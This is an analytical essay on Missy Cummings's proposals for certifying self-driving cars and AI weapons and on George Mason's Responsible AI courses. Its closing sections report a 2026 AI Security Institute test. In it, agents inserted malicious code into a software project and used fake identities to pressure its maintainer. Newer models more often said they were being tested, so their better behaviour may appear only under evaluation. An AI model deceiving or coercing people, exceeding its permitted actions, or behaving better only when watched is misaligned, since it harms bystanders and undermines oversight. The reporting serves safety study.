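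Cummings wants governments to invest in physical test ranges, perhaps sharing the cost with companies. But testers can stage only the situations they think of. She says the worst problems emerged only on public roads, which supports deploying cars gradually as well as testing them more. A regulator could do both by certifying a small fleet for a limited area after track tests. It could then require evidence from the road before allowing more cars, so that the developer would no longer be the only judge of when to expand.

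Cummings also criticizes companies for not sharing their best practices. Airlines shared accident reports when automation caused trouble in the 1990s, and she considers this key to solving the problem. If each self-driving company learns only from its own crashes, several may have to discover the same latent failure separately.

### Certifying weapons

Cummings had applied the idea of certification to weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous offensive weapons say that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". Cummings objected that the phrase could mean almost anything, including a person launching a missile from 4,000 miles away. Someone who watches a weapon until impact may have only seconds to decide, under stress and with poor information.

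She instead proposed "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the military must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than people in similar circumstances. They must also show that the weapon is protected against hacking. Cummings wants to end the indemnity that shields US manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, which would make it harder for them to let soldiers take the blame.

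Two of her examples show why she wants both layers. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. The bomb hit the location it was given, so a better guidance system would not have helped. In 1994 American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An autonomous weapon would have to identify moving targets better than those pilots did, and Cummings judged in 2019 that computer vision was not good enough. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile, which uses a form of scene matching without machine learning, already met the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets.

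Her two most recent papers on weapons appear to conflict. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a moratorium, while in the 2026 paper she recommends rigorous testing "rather than outright bans". But they differ in scope:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI | AI of all kinds, including computer vision |
| Use | Controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, on board or remotely | Weapons in general |
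| Position | Prohibit it until people can successfully model and predict hallucinations | Test and certify it, without a general ban |

A government could, without contradiction, allow a sufficiently tested missile that uses computer vision to recognize a ship and forbid the use of a language model to choose the missile's path. The 2026 paper also calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. In her 2025 slides, Cummings goes further than either paper, advising that generative AI be used "never in safety-critical systems" and giving no condition for lifting the rule.

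Cummings's 2026 argument against banning AI in weapons is in some tension with her own moratorium. She says a ban is impractical because the same AI runs smart home devices and plans the paths of commercial aircraft, but governments can prohibit one use of a technology and allow others, as her moratorium would.

Her other reason is that countries may not take part, just as some have stayed out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines. Recent diplomacy supports this concern. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the powers that refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain. But governments that won't sign a declaration may not honor a moratorium or open their weapons to the international testing she recommends.

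Cummings also applied different standards in the two years. In 2019 she asked whether a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people, and in 2025 she asked whether anyone can predict its mistakes. A weapon that made half as many errors as a human crew, but made them unpredictably, might meet the first standard but would fail the second.

### What generative AI can now do

In the 2026 paper, Cummings supports her case against generative AI with research published between 2020 and 2024. She writes that generative AI cannot reliably solve mathematical problems, that GPT-4 struggled to reason about grids and images, and that the best accuracy on spatial reasoning tasks was 53%. The 53% figure comes from a 2023 study in which Cho and colleagues tested models that generate images from written descriptions, so it is weak evidence of how well a language model could plan a route.

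Newer systems have made the claim about mathematics out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer on 49.

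Such results show great ability but not the reliability a weapon would need. One error in 50 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 11%. A mathematician can also discard any number of failed proofs and publish the one that passes a computer's check, but a weapon may have to act on its first answer, with no comparable way to check whether the vehicle ahead is a tank or an ambulance.

Consistency is still a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent attempts all correct about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

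Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. That supports Cummings's concern about systems that must interpret a physical scene. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already gotten wrong, so they were harder for AI than a random sample would be. The results also don't measure how often a model would misidentify a target. Cummings's case for a moratorium is now stronger if she bases it on inconsistency and poor perception rather than on an inability to do mathematics.

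## Teaching engineers, managers and policymakers

Certification depends on officials who can judge a developer's evidence, and Cummings says government agencies don't have enough of them. When George Mason University (2023) announced her hiring, she said the United States lacked an effective workforce for understanding, managing, buying, evaluating and testing AI. She wants people in government and industry to know which questions to ask. For example, a salesperson might tell an official that a pedestrian detector is 99% accurate. That figure means little unless the official also knows which pedestrians the company tested the detector on, in what light, and how many of the errors were missed pedestrians.

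Cummings blames educators more than officials. She told Northern Virginia Magazine that the education system "is failing the government" because it doesn't retrain people fast enough. She bases this on her own time in government and doesn't cite a survey of what officials know, so the size of the gap in their knowledge is uncertain.

### Five lessons from self-driving cars

In her 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings set out five lessons that she thinks regulators of any kind of AI should learn from self-driving cars. She also presented them in slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

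**Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation.** Cummings points out that NHTSA described driver error as only the last event in the chain of causes in 94% of crashes. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite the figure to say that drivers cause those crashes. Programmers make errors too. In April 2022, a self-driving truck operated by TuSimple hit a concrete barrier. According to the minutes in PSW Science's *Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Cummings told a Washington scientific society about a truck crash, apparently the same one, that happened because the software had failed to clear a memory buffer (a temporary store of data).

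AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Cummings's example is phantom braking, which engineers had not anticipated. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y.

**Estimating probabilities differs from judgment under uncertainty.** In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped in the middle of an intersection while turning left across traffic. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars. In her Washington lecture, Cummings described what seems to be the same crash and said that the company had not built in physics models that might have prevented it. If so, the crash is better evidence of a missing safeguard than of a limit on all AI that works with probabilities.

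**Maintaining AI is as important as creating it.** In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, a long bus with a flexible joint. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected correct lidar data. Cummings connects this to model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training. But articulated buses were not new, so Cruise's model may have been wrong from the start. Her point about maintenance still holds, because cities keep adding new vehicles and construction zones.

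AI affects the larger system around it. A self-driving car that stops in uncertain situations may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. In one case, 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations center and trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

Cummings concludes that regulators should set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits based on those limits, rather than leave safety to the companies. She had already urged a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, a few weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot.

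### Bringing expertise into government

In the same essay, Cummings argues that the government should improve pay and bonuses for people with technical skills, place its own staff in university laboratories, and reward professors who spend time in public service. She also argues that universities should offer certificates and degrees in AI to government staff at every level. She suggests that undergraduates could receive scholarships in return for a few years of government work, and that college courses on AI should be free to the public.

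She says the government could recruit such people easily, which seems optimistic because agencies have to compete with AI companies for them. The scholarships would also take years to help, since a student who accepted one in fall 2026 would normally graduate in 2030, after several more generations of AI models. Training current staff is faster, and they already know how their agencies buy and regulate things.

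### The Responsible AI certificate

George Mason teaches this group mainly through its graduate certificate in Responsible AI, which Cummings directs. The university launched the certificate alongside three other engineering certificates, and teaching began in fall 2024 (George Mason University, 2024). In the university's *New certificate program in responsible AI starting fall 2024*, Cummings said it was for the people responsible for making sure their companies or agencies adopt AI safely and effectively.

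The certificate takes 14 credits, according to the catalog of George Mason University:

| Course | Credits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning From Data, Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, Applied Predictive Analytics, or Bayesian Artificial Intelligence | 3 | To learn how AI systems work |
| Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence | 3 | To design and manage larger systems that contain AI |
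| AI Design and Deployment Risks | 3 | To find, measure and reduce the risks |
| AI: Ethics, Policy, and Society | 3 | To deal with ethical, legal and regulatory problems |
| Emerging AI & Robotics Tech Seminar | 2 | To keep up with new technology |

Students must take the one-credit seminar in at least two semesters, so the certificate takes at least that long. They can study part-time, in person or online. George Mason University's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (Graduate Certificate)* advertises a fully online version starting August 24, 2026.

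Applicants need a grade-point average of at least 3.00 out of 4.00 over the last 60 credits of their bachelor's degree. They also submit transcripts, a résumé and a one-page statement of goals, and those educated abroad must show proficiency in English. The certificate's terms don't require a technical degree, which suits the policy professionals it is partly meant for. But some of them may find the first course hard. A 2023 George Mason University syllabus for Introduction to Artificial Intelligence, one of the four options for that course, recommends that students first take two other computer science courses.

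The university promises that graduates will be able to set requirements for systems containing AI, test those systems against risk thresholds (the highest level of risk a buyer or regulator will accept) and certify them. Graduates should also be able to plan purchases, define safe levels of performance for AI in use, and run maintenance programs that include audits. These skills are close to the ones Cummings says agencies lack.

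### Learning to find risks

Cummings said in the launch announcement that she especially looked forward to teaching AI Design and Deployment Risks, because the class analyzes current problems as well as theory. George Mason's catalog entry for the certificate lists no assignments for the class. Cummings has also taught a one-day course of nearly the same name for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, and a more detailed outline of that course is available.

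AIAA's *AI Design and Deployment Risks for Aerospace Applications* has ten modules. Students compare how AI and people make decisions, then learn how engineers should update hazard analysis for AI. Other modules cover uncertainty, bias, cybersecurity and how people interact with AI. The module on testing includes the problem of what happens to a certification when the software changes, which also troubles car regulators.

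AIAA plans to teach the same ten modules in March 2027 as part of a 16-hour online course, *Systems Engineering and Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Aerospace Applications*. The three listed instructors include Jesse Kirkpatrick, Cummings's co-director at MARC, but not Cummings herself. One of the course's two main examples is collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly with crewed fighters. The instructors introduce this example in the first class and use it in the second to show how engineers set requirements and analyze risks. In the third class, students discuss testing and read a proposed framework for certifying AI in aviation. The course costs $1,145 for nonmembers.

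Kirkpatrick also teaches the certificate's ethics course, which began in spring 2025. According to George Mason University's *Dr. Kirkpatrick's course offers insight to AI*, students build scenarios, present group projects and learn to use tools such as algorithmic audits. These audits check whether a system's errors affect some people more than others.

Suppose a student audits a pedestrian detector, and the regulator accepts a miss rate of up to 7%. The student tests it on 200 images of adults and 200 of children. It misses six adults and 18 children, so it passes with an overall miss rate of 6%. But it misses 9% of the children and 3% of the adults, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The student could then recommend a separate limit for children, or more training images of them, before anyone approves the detector.

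### Managers, officials and other audiences

George Mason also designed a three-day course, *Responsible AI*, for managers and senior staff, who may not have time for a certificate. It covers many of the same topics as the certificate, including how to test AI, plan its purchase and audit it afterward. The course takes place in person in Arlington or at an organization's own site. In November 2025 the university listed the dates as "to be announced" but was still inviting inquiries about group training. It's unclear how often the course has run.

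Cummings had announced the certificate and a master's degree focused on responsible AI at a roundtable she led in June 2023. George Mason now has a master's degree in AI, but its catalog lists her risks course as one of six choices for an elective, so students can earn the degree without taking it.

At the invitation-only roundtable, Cummings began by asking what AI is, and argued that people are much better than machines at filling in missing information. She said that if she briefly flashed a picture of a stop sign, everyone in the room would recognize it, but a self-driving car might not. She also warned that if companies let ChatGPT write their mission statements, the statements would all be the same within five years. George Mason University's *AI's future discussed at roundtable* (2023) mentions guests from local universities and technology companies but none from government, the group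 whose lack of training worries her most.

At her Washington lecture that December, a member of the scientific society asked about testing standards for non-deterministic AI. Cummings replied that there were none and that nobody required companies to show how they had tested their cars. She was more hopeful about slow shuttles and food delivery over short distances. Forty-nine people attended, and another 380 watched the video in its first two weeks.

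She was blunter at Elon University in November 2024, saying that nothing from a large language model "can be trusted at all", according to the university's *Missy Cummings shows risks of unfettered AI in Voices of Discovery lecture*. That is a sensible warning to a doctor tempted to use an unchecked summary of a patient's record, but it is wrong as a general rule, because people can rely on an AI's answer when they have a good way to check it. A programmer, for example, can run tests on a model's code before using it.

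### Evidence of results

It is hard to tell how well any of this teaching works. George Mason University's online listing for the certificate gives no figures for enrollment, completion or graduates' jobs, and no measurements of what students learned. The program was still accepting students two years after it began, so there was presumably some demand, and its content fits the problem Cummings describes. But neither fact shows that an official who takes the certificate will buy safer systems or write better rules.

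The university could test this fairly cheaply by giving officials a flawed test plan before and after the course and counting how many of the flaws they find. One flaw might be the claim that 50 runs without a miss prove a car's miss rate is below 1%, when showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 such runs. Officials still waiting to take the course could do the same exercise for comparison, since people also learn on the job.

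### What "AI safety" means in the courses

In these courses, AI safety mostly means making a system reliable and limiting the harm when it fails. Students look for hazards, test for them, learn the relevant law and keep the system up to date. AIAA's 2027 outline describes safety and security as preventing harm by making sure AI systems work reliably, securely and "with proper safeguards".

Many AI researchers also use the term for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A misaligned system might capably pursue a goal nobody wanted. No module in the AIAA outlines names this problem, but "AI & Safety" is a broad title and the 2027 course includes a session on making AI "align with human values", so instructors may well discuss it.

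Cummings dismisses fears that AI is becoming superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. In the essay for IEEE Spectrum, she complained that industry and "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans" had too much influence on discussions of regulation. She called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI or even a pause, and asked for "less hysteria and more education". Her reason was that neural networks lack judgment and struggle when the world doesn't match their training data.

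Cummings was still mainly worried about unpredictability when she spoke to Physics Today in September 2026. She said people had even asked her about putting generative AI inside nuclear reactors, and her answer was "No, no, no, no, no!"

### When a capable model pursues the wrong aim

The opposing argument is that developers train AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, to complete difficult tasks, and an agent that is good at this will look for another method when the obvious one fails. Unless its training has also taught it which methods are unacceptable, it may choose one that hurts somebody. Greater ability could make the harm worse, because the agent can find and carry out more elaborate plans. The argument doesn't depend on machines having already outsmarted people.

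Something similar happened in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake identities online to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

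The testers had also made mistakes. Cyber Daily reported that they had set up the challenges with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents toward more extreme methods, and hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. They had also deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and similar ones at AI companies shared the same failure, a lack of monitoring.

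Cummings would probably agree with him. She said at Elon that nobody should let generative AI loose "without a human babysitter", and the hazard analysis she teaches is meant to catch mistakes like these. The agents were trying to complete a task the testers had given them, so the incident doesn't show that they had long-term goals of their own.

But unreliability alone does not explain what the agents did. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Its attacks therefore differ from the mistake of a car that brakes for a shadow because it has misread the scene.

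The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often produced statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. Repeating the test hundreds of times would not solve this, because the model could detect the test every time. Students learning to certify AI agents would need to know how to design tests that are hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and how to monitor agents after they pass.
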